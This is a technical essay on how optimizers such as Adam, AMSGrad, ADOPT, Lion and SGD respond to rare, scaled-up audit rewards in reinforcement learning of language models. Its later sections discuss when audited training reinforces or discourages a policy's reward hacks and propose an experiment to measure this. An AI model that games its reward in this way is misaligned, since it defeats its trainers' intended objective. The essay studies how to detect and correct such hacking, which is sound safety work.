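AdaMax, which Kingma and Ba proposed along with Adam, is one of two Adam variants that divide by a maximum. Its denominator is the larger of β2·v and |g|, with no squares or square root. A spike of 100s immediately makes that denominator 100 times larger. The spike moves the parameter only about 1α, and routine updates then take about 4,500 steps to return to within 10% of their normal size. The slowdown loses about as much progress as 3,600 ordinary steps would make, more than twice as much as with Adam.

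Like Adam, AdaMax can move in the wrong direction. Heilman and Mohanty extend their three-step counterexample to AdaMax, again for any fixed β1 and β2. With β1 = 0, β2 = 0.95 and slopes of 2, −1 and −1, AdaMax drifts upward by 0.080α every three steps, three times as fast as Adam.

AMSGrad keeps Adam's v but divides by the largest value v has ever had:

v̂ ← max(v̂, v)

θ ← θ − α·m/√v̂

Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, work through AMSGrad's first steps on the problem with slopes of 1,010 and −10. v starts at zero, and the first steep slope raises it to 1,020.1. One step later v has fallen to 1,019.2, but v̂ remains at 1,020.1 and never decreases.

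With the standard spike, AMSGrad moves the parameter 30.2α, about as far as Adam. Every later routine step is then 3.3 times shorter. After about 2,200 steps, AMSGrad has lost more progress than Adam ever does, and after 10,000 it has lost the equivalent of about 7,000 ordinary steps. A shorter memory makes this worse. With β2 = 0.95, the spike raises the denominator 22-fold. Adam recovers quickly and loses only 96 steps, whereas AMSGrad's steps stay 22 times shorter for the rest of the run.

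In return, AMSGrad corrects the direction, because once v̂ stops rising, the denominator is constant and the average step is proportional to the true gradient. In the +1 and −10 example with β2 = 0.95 and an audit rate of 0.01%, Adam moved the parameter 33α the wrong way for every ten audits. After one failure, AMSGrad moves it up by 0.45α for each +1 and down by 4.5α for each −10. The net movement per ten audits is −0.45α, which has the right sign.

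The correction starts only after the first failure, though. Until then, v̂ reflects only rewards of +1, and each of those moves the parameter up by about 4.5α. On average, nine of them arrive before the first failure and move the parameter up by about 40α in total. The parameter then falls by a net 0.45α per ten audits, so undoing the rise takes about 900 audits, or 140,000 steps at that audit rate.

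### AMSGrad's regret bound and its limits

For convex losses, the main term of the regret bound that Reddi and colleagues prove is

D²·√K/(α·(1 − β1)) · Σ √v̂

where D is the width of the allowed range, the sum runs over parameters, and v̂ has its final value. If β1 decays during training, the whole bound grows roughly as √K, so the regret per step falls to zero. The standard spike raises the affected parameter's share of this term 3.3-fold.

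The first version of the proof wrongly replaced a changing β1 with its largest value in a sum. That step is valid only for positive terms, and the terms in this sum can be negative. Tran and Le pointed this out in April 2019, and twelve days later Reddi, Kale and Kumar published a corrected proof with an extra constant factor in the bound. According to Heilman and Mohanty, later work also proved regret of order √K for a constant β1 below √β2. They observe that Adam still seems more widely used.

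These bounds cover convex losses. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a non-convex problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum of the average loss. The loss is x·w²/2, where w is the parameter and x is either 1 or −1 + a with equal probability, for some negative a. The average loss has its maximum at w = 0, so an optimizer should move away from that point.

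This can fail with SGD. With a = −1 and a learning rate of 0.8, each step multiplies w by either 0.2 or 2.6. The average factor is 1.4, so the mean of w grows. But one step of each kind multiplies w by 0.52, so in a typical run w shrinks to zero. The gradient noise is proportional to w, so it vanishes there too, and nothing pushes w away from zero again. AMSGrad behaves like SGD once v̂ stops changing, so it has the same problem.

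In simulations with a = −0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2, AMSGrad went to the maximum with and without momentum. Adam went there without momentum, but with momentum it stayed away from both the maximum and the minimum. The proof covers β1 = 0 (no momentum) and a fixed learning rate below 1.

The two gradients in this failure are about equally common and similar in size, so rare spikes don't cause it. The failure could still matter for policies, because a policy that has almost stopped producing some output gets almost no gradient from that output. Both the signal and the noise then vanish, as they do at w = 0.

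### AdaShift and ADOPT

Adam's average step can go wrong because each gradient helps to determine its own denominator. Leaving the current gradient out removes the cause. Without momentum, the step becomes

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α·g_t/√v_(t−1)

When g_t arrives, v_(t−1) is already fixed by earlier gradients. Given that past, the average step is therefore

−α·E[g_t]/√v_(t−1)

which has the right sign for every parameter, at any β2 and any audit rate. On a curved loss, the average step is zero only where the true gradient is zero. In the example with data of 10 and 0, this method settles at the mean for small learning rates, where Adam with β2 = 0.95 settled a fifth too low.

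Momentum brings the problem back, because m and v_(t−1) contain some of the same older gradients. AdaShift, by Zhou and colleagues, solves this by building m from only the latest n gradients and dividing by v from n steps ago. A small n leaves little momentum, while a large n makes the denominator out of date.

Taniguchi, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *ADOPT*, avoid that choice by normalizing each gradient before it enters the momentum:

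1. m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g/max(√v, ε), where v does not yet include g.
2. θ ← θ − α·m
3. v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

ADOPT divides the standard spike by s, so the spike enters m as (1 − 0.9)·100 = 10. The first step is 10α long, the next is 9α, and the total is 100α regardless of β2. The spike's square then enters v and raises the denominator for the routine gradients that follow, as in Adam. ADOPT therefore loses the same 1,540 ordinary steps with β2 = 0.999, or 96 with β2 = 0.95. AdaShift gives the same totals with different timing.

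ADOPT's full-size spikes are enough to correct the wrong proxy in the earlier example, where the gradient is −1 on 99% of steps and +199 on the remaining 1%, the audits. With β2 = 0.95, the proxy steps between two audits add up to about 30α under both Adam and ADOPT. Each audit moves the parameter back by about 4α under Adam and by about 60α on average under ADOPT.

### What happens after a quiet gap

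In a pure scheme, where only audits supply gradients, the same design becomes dangerous. Suppose every audit has gradient G, the last one came d steps ago, and earlier ones have faded from v. The next audit then moves the parameter by

α·β2^(−(d−1)/2)/√(1 − β2)

which grows exponentially with the gap. With β2 = 0.95 and an audit rate of 0.01%, the average gap at a batch size of 64 is about 156 steps, and an audit after such a gap moves the parameter 238α. About one gap in seven is longer than 300 steps, and after those the movement exceeds 9,500α. Averaged over random gaps, the movement is infinite when N is below about one half, unless something else limits it. The average direction is right, but in any single run the parameter's position depends mostly on the verdict that followed the longest gap.

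ε does set a limit, at α·G/ε for one audit, though with G = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁸ that is still 1,000α. Adam moves the parameter at most about 31α in the same case.

Taniguchi and colleagues saw a related instability when near-zero gradients at the start of training left v close to zero, for example in layers initialized to zero. They propose a second version of ADOPT that clips each normalized gradient at a threshold c. Its convergence rate stays the same if c grows as the fourth root of the step number t.

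Clipping at that threshold brings back part of Adam's problem, because it shrinks the step from a rare large gradient. If c equals t^(1/4), it is 10 at step 10,000, so the standard spike moves the parameter 10α instead of 100α. The spike would be clipped until step 100 million. In the wrong-proxy example with a long memory, the average step points the wrong way until c reaches about 5, around step 600.

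### ADOPT's guarantee and experiments

For a smooth objective, ADOPT's squared gradient norm (in a slightly weakened average) falls as 1/√K with any β2, provided the learning rate is proportional to 1/√K. The theorem requires a bound on the average squared gradient, which grows as 1/q for audits. Convergence proofs for AMSGrad on non-convex problems instead require a bound on the largest squared gradient, which grows as 1/q². The same analysis for RMSprop leaves an error that does not shrink with longer runs unless β2 approaches 1.

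A toy experiment in the paper resembles a mixed audit scheme. The slope is k² with probability 1/k and −k otherwise, so its average is +1 for any k. With k = 10, Adam reached the optimum only at β2 = 0.999, while AMSGrad and ADOPT reached it at every β2 tested, from 0.1 to 0.999. With k = 50, the slope was 2,500 on 2% of steps and −50 on the others. Adam failed even at β2 = 0.999, AMSGrad became extremely slow, and ADOPT still converged quickly.

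The condition on N from the earlier counterexamples predicts Adam's failure at k = 50. The true gradient there is 2% of the opposing push, so success requires N above about 25, but N was 20 with β2 = 0.999. In the paper's ablations, ADOPT also failed when it had only one of its two changes.

Results on ordinary training favor ADOPT by small margins:

- On ImageNet image classification, it reached 81.50% accuracy after 300 passes through the data, against 81.26% for AdamW and 81.17% for AMSGrad.
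- After fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on instructions, the score on a broad knowledge test was 42.13 with ADOPT and 41.2 with Adam.
- In GPT-2 pretraining with a batch size of 480, both methods worked and ADOPT did slightly better.

When the batch size in the GPT-2 comparison fell to 96, however, Adam's loss spiked early and training failed to converge, while ADOPT remained stable. This fits the theory, but the experiment otherwise kept the default settings. Marek and colleagues would have raised β2 for the smaller batch, so averaging squared gradients over too few steps may explain part of Adam's failure.

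The paper also claims that ADOPT gets better results than Adam in deep reinforcement learning for continuous control. These tasks usually give a reward at every step, so better results on them would not show how ADOPT handles rare audits.

### Sign methods and Lion

SignSGD moves every parameter by α in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, however large the gradient is. A spike doesn't shorten later steps, because signSGD has no v for it to increase.

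The drawback of using only the sign of the gradient g is that the average step follows whichever sign is more common. Yu and colleagues proved that a rare gradient with the opposite sign cannot reverse that direction, however large it is. Using the sign of m, the moving average of gradients, lets large gradients sometimes determine the direction of the step.

If the routine gradients are steady and the spike has the opposite sign, then with β1 = 0.9 the spike reverses the sign of m for 22 steps and moves the parameter by 22α. A spike ten times larger would reverse the sign for 44 steps, so the movement grows only with the logarithm of the spike's size. A spike with the same sign as the routine gradients doesn't change the updates.

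Lion blends its running average with the current gradient and steps according to the sign of the result. It uses one decay rate for the average and another for the blend. If these are 0.99 and 0.9, a spike that opposes the routine gradients and is 100 times their size reverses only one step, because it barely cancels the routine gradients already in the average. A spike 1,000 times their size reverses about 220 steps. Lion's response to an audit can therefore change abruptly when the trainer changes the audit rate and scales the rewards to match.

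With momentum, the pure scheme keeps moving the parameter at full speed after an audit, because m shrinks toward zero but keeps its sign until a later audit reverses it. The average gap between audits is 156 steps, so one audit moves the parameter 156α on average. In the +1 and −10 example, the parameter would move the wrong way nine tenths of the time.

A longer average fixes this. In that example, m has the right sign more often than not when its memory covers more than about ten audits. At the 0.1% audit rate with 64 outputs per batch, that takes a memory of about 160 steps, compared with the usual 10.

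### Muon, and guarantees for sign methods

Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It splits the momentum matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to 1 before taking a step. A spike concentrated in one direction would move the matrix by α along that direction, while steps along the other directions could keep their full size. For an ordinary weight matrix, the gradient from one audited output has at most one such direction per token in the prompt and output combined, so auditing a short answer to a short prompt may affect only a small share of a large matrix's directions.

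For a single parameter, Muon reduces to the sign of m. Heilman and Mohanty use this to extend their counterexample. On slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, if δ is small enough, m is positive once and negative twice in each cycle, so Muon takes one step in the right direction and two in the wrong direction. It moves a net α in the wrong direction every three steps, whereas Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.95 drifted only 0.027α.

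Momentum limits how often this happens. With β1 = 0.9, Muon fails on this sequence only when the steep slope is between 2 and about 2.011. If the sequence is in random order, the upper end is roughly 2.04. The matrix version of the theorem uses a loss that depends on only one diagonal entry of the matrix, so it doesn't describe how errors in many directions would combine.

Despite these examples, sign methods have strong guarantees when momentum is long enough. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, prove the best possible rate, K^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), for signSGD with momentum, Lion, Muon and a Muon variant called Muonlight. For signSGD with one output per step, the bound is proportional to

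(σ^(p/(p−1))/K)^((p−1)/(3p−2))

For audits, σ grows as q^(−(p−1)/p), so σ^(p/(p−1)) grows as 1/q for any p. The bound therefore depends on q·K, the total number of audits in the run. If the audit rate falls by a factor of 100, the optimizer needs 100 times as many steps for the same bound, but no more audits. This is a much better guarantee than AdaGrad's.

The theorem avoids the majority-vote problem because its β1 depends on the noise. At p = 2, with an audit rate of 1%, a run of 10,000 steps and the problem's other constants set to 1, its formula gives β1 = 0.999. The memory is then 1,000 steps and contains ten audits on average. With the usual β1 of 0.9, the memory would contain 0.1 audits on average, and the guarantee would not apply.

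The theorem also allows noise that grows with the true gradient, but this can require very large batches. If the growing part of the noise can be as large as the gradient, signSGD needs at least 8,192 samples per step at p = 2 and about 741,000 at p = 1.5. GPT-2 pretraining runs in the paper support this noise model for ordinary language data, where every batch has a dense gradient.

### The same spike in each update rule

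The table uses G = 100s, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and α is the length of an ordinary step just before the spike. For the sign methods with momentum, the spike has the opposite sign to steady routine gradients. The fourth column gives the routine progress lost over the 10,000 steps after the spike, measured in ordinary steps.

| Optimizer | Movement from the spike | Later routine steps | Progress lost | Average direction |
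|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100α | Normal | 0 | Right |
| Adam | 30.3α | 3.3 times shorter at first, near normal after 3,750 steps | 1,540 | Right if N is large enough |
| AdaMax | 1α | 100 times shorter at first, near normal after 4,500 steps | 3,600 | Can be wrong at any fixed β1 and β2 |
| AdaGrad, spike at step 1,000 | 30α | 3.3 times shorter at first, close to a run without the spike after 41,600 steps | 2,100 | Right after enough audits |
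| AMSGrad | 30.2α | 3.3 times shorter for the rest of the run | 7,000 | Right once v̂ stops rising |
| AdaShift and ADOPT | 100α | As with Adam | 1,540 | Right, but steps can be huge after a quiet gap |
| SignSGD without momentum | 1α | Normal | 1 | Follows the majority of gradients |
| Sign of m, and Muon with one parameter | 22α | Normal after 22 steps | 22 | Right if m covers enough audits |
| Lion with decay rates 0.9 and 0.99 | 1α | Normal | 1 | Right if its average covers enough audits |

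## What reinforcement learning experiments show

Most teams that train language models with reinforcement learning use AdamW, largely because it works well in pretraining. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning needs AdamW. The result matters for rare audits because SGD's average step points in the right direction at any audit rate, and because the usual objection to SGD is that it trains large language models badly.

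### SGD against AdamW

Mukherjee and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and a Llama model with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 256 prompts with four answers per prompt, and the runs lasted about 270 steps. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. They also tested RMSprop, which is Adam with β1 = 0, and SGD with momentum. The table gives the average score on six mathematics and science benchmarks under two limits on answer length.

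| Model and answer limit (tokens) | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

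SGD scored higher than AdamW in five of the six rows, but the scores have no error bars and most of the gaps are small. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the average by 0.56 points, which is larger than three of the six gaps.

SGD had a clearer lead on programming problems. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher after training with SGD, though the lead shrank to 1.6 points when the model had ten attempts. AdamW did slightly better in a 500-step run on tasks that grew harder as the model improved, averaging 64.5 against 63.0 at the longest answer limit. When the training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict rewards, AdamW also led on one set of competition problems, by 1.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 6.0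 for the smaller one.

In all these runs an automatic check scored every answer, so there were no audits and no rare, scaled-up rewards. The results show that SGD can train these models when rewards are dense, but not how well it works when gradients are rare and large.

The learning-rate tests give a rough idea of how rare audits could become before SGD failed. With Qwen3-8B, SGD reached similar final rewards at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01, and collapsed at 10. In the pure scheme, the typical size of the batch gradient grows as 1/√q when noise dominates it. At a learning rate of 0.1, auditing 1% of outputs would therefore make SGD's steps about as large as they are at a learning rate of 1 with every output audited, which still worked. Auditing 0.01% would make them about as large as at a learning rate of 10. The trainer would then have to lower the learning rate, but SGD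 already learned too slowly at 0.01 with dense rewards.

### What momentum and the denominator contributed

Mukherjee and colleagues also recorded the optimizer's m and v and the current gradient at step 50 for 430 million parameters of Qwen3-1.7B, both in reinforcement learning and in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. The standard deviation of √v across parameters was about 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. They took this as a sign that a separate learning rate for each parameter matters less in reinforcement learning.

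That inference is weak, because dividing every gradient by 22 would also make the standard deviation 22 times smaller without changing Adam's steps (apart from the effect of ε). The relevant quantity is the relative difference in √v between parameters, which another measurement in the paper shows was large. The effective learning rate, α/(√v + ε), ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most parameters between 1 and 10. With α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, this rate cannot exceed 100, so at the top of the range ε determined the step and v had almost no effect.

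The benchmark scores are better evidence. RMSprop differs from plain SGD only in the denominator, and its average over the six rows is only about 0.3 points higher, so the denominator made little difference with dense rewards. RMSprop also beat AdamW in every row, which suggests that momentum didn't help. But Mukherjee and colleagues reported the better of two learning rates for RMSprop, whereas AdamW always used 10⁻⁶, so the extra tuning could explain this small lead.

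Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the current gradient and m just before m was updated. This similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They suggest that the policy changes so much between steps that old gradients no longer apply. Noise could produce the same result even if the policy did not change, because two independent and very noisy gradients in 430 million dimensions are almost perpendicular. In that case, m would still point in the right direction on average. Rare audits would add noise and push the similarity closer to zero, so a low value alone is not a reason to drop momentum in audited training.

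SGD with momentum fell furthest behind AdamW when training Qwen3-8B with the shorter answer limit, scoring 47.1 to AdamW's 55.6. Almost all of that gap comes from the two benchmarks with 30 problems each. On the other four benchmarks, SGD with momentum did slightly better on average than plain SGD in this setting.

### How many parameters each optimizer changed

The paper claims that SGD changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters, though some runs exceeded that figure. It counts a parameter as changed if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵. In the mathematics runs, SGD changed 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, while AdamW changed 8.7% and RMSprop 13.5%. SGD changed 0.06% of Qwen3-1.7B's parameters on both mathematics and programming, and 0.16% in the 500-step run.

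Step sizes explain part of the difference. The effective learning rates above imply that √v was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for most parameters. At a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives an SGD step of 10⁻⁸, and 270 such steps in the same direction add up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, too little to count as a change. AdamW ordinarily takes steps of up to 10⁻⁶, so a parameter can pass the threshold after about ten steps in one direction. The number of changed parameters therefore doesn't show that the others were irrelevant to the task.

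Adding momentum to SGD left the share almost unchanged, so Adam's denominator spreads the updates over more parameters. The earlier two-parameter example suggests the same would happen in audits, where Adam moves a parameter with little effect on the audited output much further than that effect justifies. In the reinforcement learning runs, the extra movement had no consistent effect on benchmark scores, but this doesn't show whether it affects unrelated behavior.

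### Reward scale in group-based training

In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) write ten methods of the GRPO family as one formula and prove that AdamW makes them insensitive to reward scale. This result is a mathematical derivation rather than an experimental finding. Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies their differences from the group average by the same constant, which Adam cancels as described earlier. The proof holds only if ε is negligible and the objective has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, so the cancellation would not have been exact in their runs.

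Several of the ten methods, including the original GRPO, also divide by the group's standard deviation. This cancels a constant factor before the gradient reaches any optimizer, so even SGD would be unaffected by it. AdamW's cancellation therefore matters mainly for methods that leave out this division, such as Dr. GRPO. Those are also the methods that suit inverse-weighted audits, because the division biased the average push toward hacks in the example by Li and colleagues.

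Subtracting the group average also makes an audit change the training signal for unaudited answers. Suppose the audit rate is 1% and, in a group of eight answers, one is audited and receives a reward of 1. In the pure scheme, the scaled rewards are 100 for the audited answer and 0 for the others, with an average of 12.5. The audited answer then counts as +87.5 and each of the other seven as −12.5, whatever its quality. These penalties cancel on average over many groups, but under Adam they enter v along with the rest of the spike, so they raise the denominator for parameters that the audited answer may not have affected.

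Fontana and colleagues also prove that momentum can undermine the clipping in PPO and GRPO. These methods often take several steps on one batch, and clipping removes the reward gradient from tokens whose probabilities have already changed too much. But the momentum term m still contains the earlier gradients and keeps moving the parameters. If the gradient was steady before it vanished, the parameter moves about 9α further with β1 = 0.9. After an isolated audit in the pure scheme with β2 = 0.999, the parameter moves 31.8α in total but only 3.16α on the audited step. The other 90% or so happens on later steps, where this kind of clipping can't prevent it.

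### Heavy tails in PPO

Large gradients were a known problem in reinforcement learning before language models became its main use. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured them on eight simulated robot-control tasks. Their main measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. They report its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution.

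The gradients' tails became heavier as training went on. When the data came from the current policy, the advantage caused the heavy tails. PPO multiplies each action's gradient by this number, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. Without that multiplier, the gradients had light tails throughout training. The extreme advantages were mostly negative, because the network that predicts rewards predicted too much reward for some bad actions. When PPO took more steps on the same data, the ratio between an action's new and old probability, which also multiplies the gradient, made the tails heavier.

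An audit works in a similar way, by multiplying an ordinary gradient by a number that is usually 0 and occasionally 1/q. If |r·s| is the same for every output, the kurtosis of the gradient size in the pure scheme is

1/(q·(1 − q)) − 3

On the scale that Garg and colleagues use, this gives about 3.1 at an audit rate of 1% and 5.6 at 0.1%. A small sample can easily miss such a tail. At an audit rate of 0.1%, 1,000 outputs have a 37% chance of containing no audit, and would then show no spike.

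Garg and colleagues found that large gradients hurt training. Capping the most negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved results on five of the eight tasks. They also removed PPO's usual clipping and replaced the average gradient with a robust alternative. They split the batch into blocks, averaged the gradients within each block, and took the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. On seven tasks, this method clearly beat PPO without clipping and came close to standard PPO.

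Neither remedy would suit rare audits. The extreme values in those tasks came from a prediction error, while a large negative value in an audited run often means the audit caught a failure, which is its purpose. The geometric median would be worse. If only one of a batch's eight blocks contains an audit, the other seven have zero gradients in the pure scheme, so the median is exactly zero and the audit has no effect.

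*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes a case where rare, large updates were useful. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often begin a new line of reasoning, but the model rarely produced them. Their probabilities changed by large ratios in the first update on each batch, so clipping removed them from later updates on the same batch. The developers instead capped each token's weight, which shrinks a rare token's gradient but keeps its direction. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched the competition-mathematics score of an existing method, DAPO, in half as many steps. However, the test compared complete training methods and involved no audits, so it is only indirect evidence for capping rare, large signals instead of removing them.

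### When gradients grow and stay large

An audit spike lasts for one step, but the gradient can also jump to a new level and stay there, for example when the agent starts learning from new data. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derive Adam's response to a lasting jump. If a steady gradient becomes k times larger, the length of step n after the jump, in units of α, is

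(β1^n + k·(1 − β1^n))/√(β2^n + k²·(1 − β2^n))

With β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and a very large k, the first step is 3.16α long, and the longest is about 6.6α, at step 12.

The measured jumps in gradient norm were much smaller. In PPO runs on Craftax-Classic, a survival game, the gradient norm rose by about 29% after each new batch of data and then fell below its starting level. A lasting rise of 29% would make Adam's steps at most 27% longer.

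Their remedy, Adam-Rel, keeps m and v but resets the step counter in the bias correction whenever the objective changes. It performed well:

- With DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, on ten Atari games, Adam-Rel scored 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for Adam and 23.5% for a version that also erased m and v.
- With PPO, it beat Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games.
- On Craftax-Classic, it beat Adam on every measure, averaged over eight runs.

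Setting β1 equal to β2, which several convergence proofs favor, did not improve on Adam with PPO on either Atari or Craftax.

The measured jumps were modest, so the gains probably don't come from preventing large steps. Resetting the counter restores the bias-correction factor from the start of training, which shrinks the steps further over the first dozen updates. Ellis and colleagues note that over the short cycles common in PPO, this acts like a learning rate that decreases within each batch.

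Resetting the counter at every audit, which a trainer could do because they know when audits happen, would make the audits' influence even smaller. In the pure scheme, an isolated audit would move the parameter 6.0α in total instead of 31.8α, the same as an audit at the first step of training. In the mixed scheme, a spike of 100 times the routine gradient would move it about 5.7α instead of 30.3α, and the reset would also shorten the routine steps.

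### Gradient sizes and the choice of β2 and ε

*MiniMax-M1* reports gradients ranging in size from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴. Gradients at neighboring steps were only weakly correlated, consistent with the near-zero similarity that Mukherjee and colleagues found. The developers chose β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻¹⁵, and warned that the defaults in the verl training software, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, can prevent convergence.

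The warning concerns both settings together, and the change in ε alone could account for the whole problem. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, an ε of 10⁻⁸ makes Adam's step a million times smaller than α, whatever the value of β2. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the step is about 0.9α. The warning is therefore not evidence against a long memory in v.

The distinction matters because rare audits call for a high β2. Suppose routine gradients are 10⁻¹⁴ and an audit produces one of 10⁻¹². With the verl defaults, the audit moves the parameter only 0.0001α in total. The *MiniMax-M1* settings raise this to 5.8α, and combining their small ε with β2 = 0.999 would raise it to about 29α. That combination would also lengthen the recovery, but it would retain more audited steps in v.

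The table's last column applies the earlier threshold for isolated audits (ε times the square root of the memory length) to three published settings.

| Settings | β2 | ε | Audit gradient below which ε takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl defaults, matching the AdamW runs of Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Common practice in game and control tasks, from Ellis and colleagues | 0.999 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
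| *MiniMax-M1* | 0.95 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Ellis and colleagues explain that the larger ε makes Adam less sensitive to sudden large gradients. Many implementations for these tasks also clip the gradient before Adam receives it, so Adam would never get the full gradient from a scaled-up audit reward. Fontana and colleagues note that published work often leaves out the value of ε. Without that value and typical gradient sizes, readers can't tell whether Adam would respond to the size of an audited reward or only to its sign.

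### An experiment that varies the audit rate

None of these studies compares optimizers while lowering the audit rate and keeping the expected reward fixed. ADOPT's published test doesn't do this either; it used control tasks, where rewards are usually dense. The experiment would take fairly little compute in an environment such as Countdown-Code, where the strict check takes almost none. The trainer could run the strict check on every output, pass only a random sample of the verdicts to the optimizer, and use the rest to calculate the true policy gradient.

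A reasonable design would use the mixed scheme with audit rates of 100%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, without gradient clipping or division by the group's standard deviation. It would compare SGD with Adam and ADOPT, testing both adaptive optimizers at β2 = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. With five random seeds for each of the 28 combinations, that makes 140 runs. Several seeds are necessary because, at the lowest audit rate, a run of 1,000 steps with 64 outputs each would include only about 64 audits. Only about 16 of those would find a hack, even if the hack rate stayed at its starting level.

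The next table gives N, the average number of corrected steps within v's memory, when the hack rate is 25.4%, as it was at the start of Li and colleagues' runs.

| Audit rate | Steps with a large correction | N with β2 = 0.95 | N with β2 = 0.99 | N with β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 16 | 81 | 807 |
| 1% | 15% | 3.0 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 16 |

With these rewards, the proxy favors hacks with a strength of 1.2, and the full correction opposes them with a strength of 2.0. By the earlier condition on N, Adam should switch between reinforcing and discouraging hacks at roughly N = 1. At the 0.1% audit rate, it should reinforce hacks with β2 = 0.95, make little progress against them with 0.99, and discourage them with 0.999. SGD and ADOPT should discourage hacks on average at every audit rate, but their results should vary more between runs as audits become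 rarer.

The hack rate alone would not reveal why an optimizer failed, so the trainer should also measure how far the audits moved the parameters. For Adam this takes two extra running averages: m_a, which contains only the audit corrections, and v_0, which leaves them out. Without ε and the bias correction, the step divides exactly into three parts:

m/√v = (m − m_a)/√v_0 + m_a/√v + (m − m_a)·(1/√v − 1/√v_0)

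The update has three parts: the step that the proxy would have produced alone, the audits' direct contribution, and the change that the audits cause in the proxy's steps by raising the denominator. The dot product of each part with the true policy gradient shows how much that part helps or harms the intended objective. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the two averages would take about 24 GB of memory. SGD has no third part. For ADOPT, the trainer would apply the same split to each gradient before it enters m.

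This accounting uses the gradients from the actual run. Kyo's experiments showed that such calculations can be wrong by a factor of ten when a different training path would have produced different gradients. To measure an audit's full effect, the trainer would also need to restart from a saved checkpoint and compare runs with and without that audit.

The experiments should also account for the learning rate, because Adam's average step shrinks as audits become rarer, even when its direction is right. One set of runs should keep the learning rate that works best at a 100% audit rate, and another should retune it at each audit rate. If Adam falls behind only in the first set, its steps were too short. If it also falls behind after retuning, but catches up when β2 is raised at the same audit rate, the likely cause is that each spike shrinks its own step. Running ADOPT would test this further,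 because it removes that effect but still slows down after each spike.

A few runs in the pure scheme, with and without the factor 1/q, would also test the scale result of Fontana and colleagues. According to that result, the factor should make almost no difference under Adam when ε is negligible.
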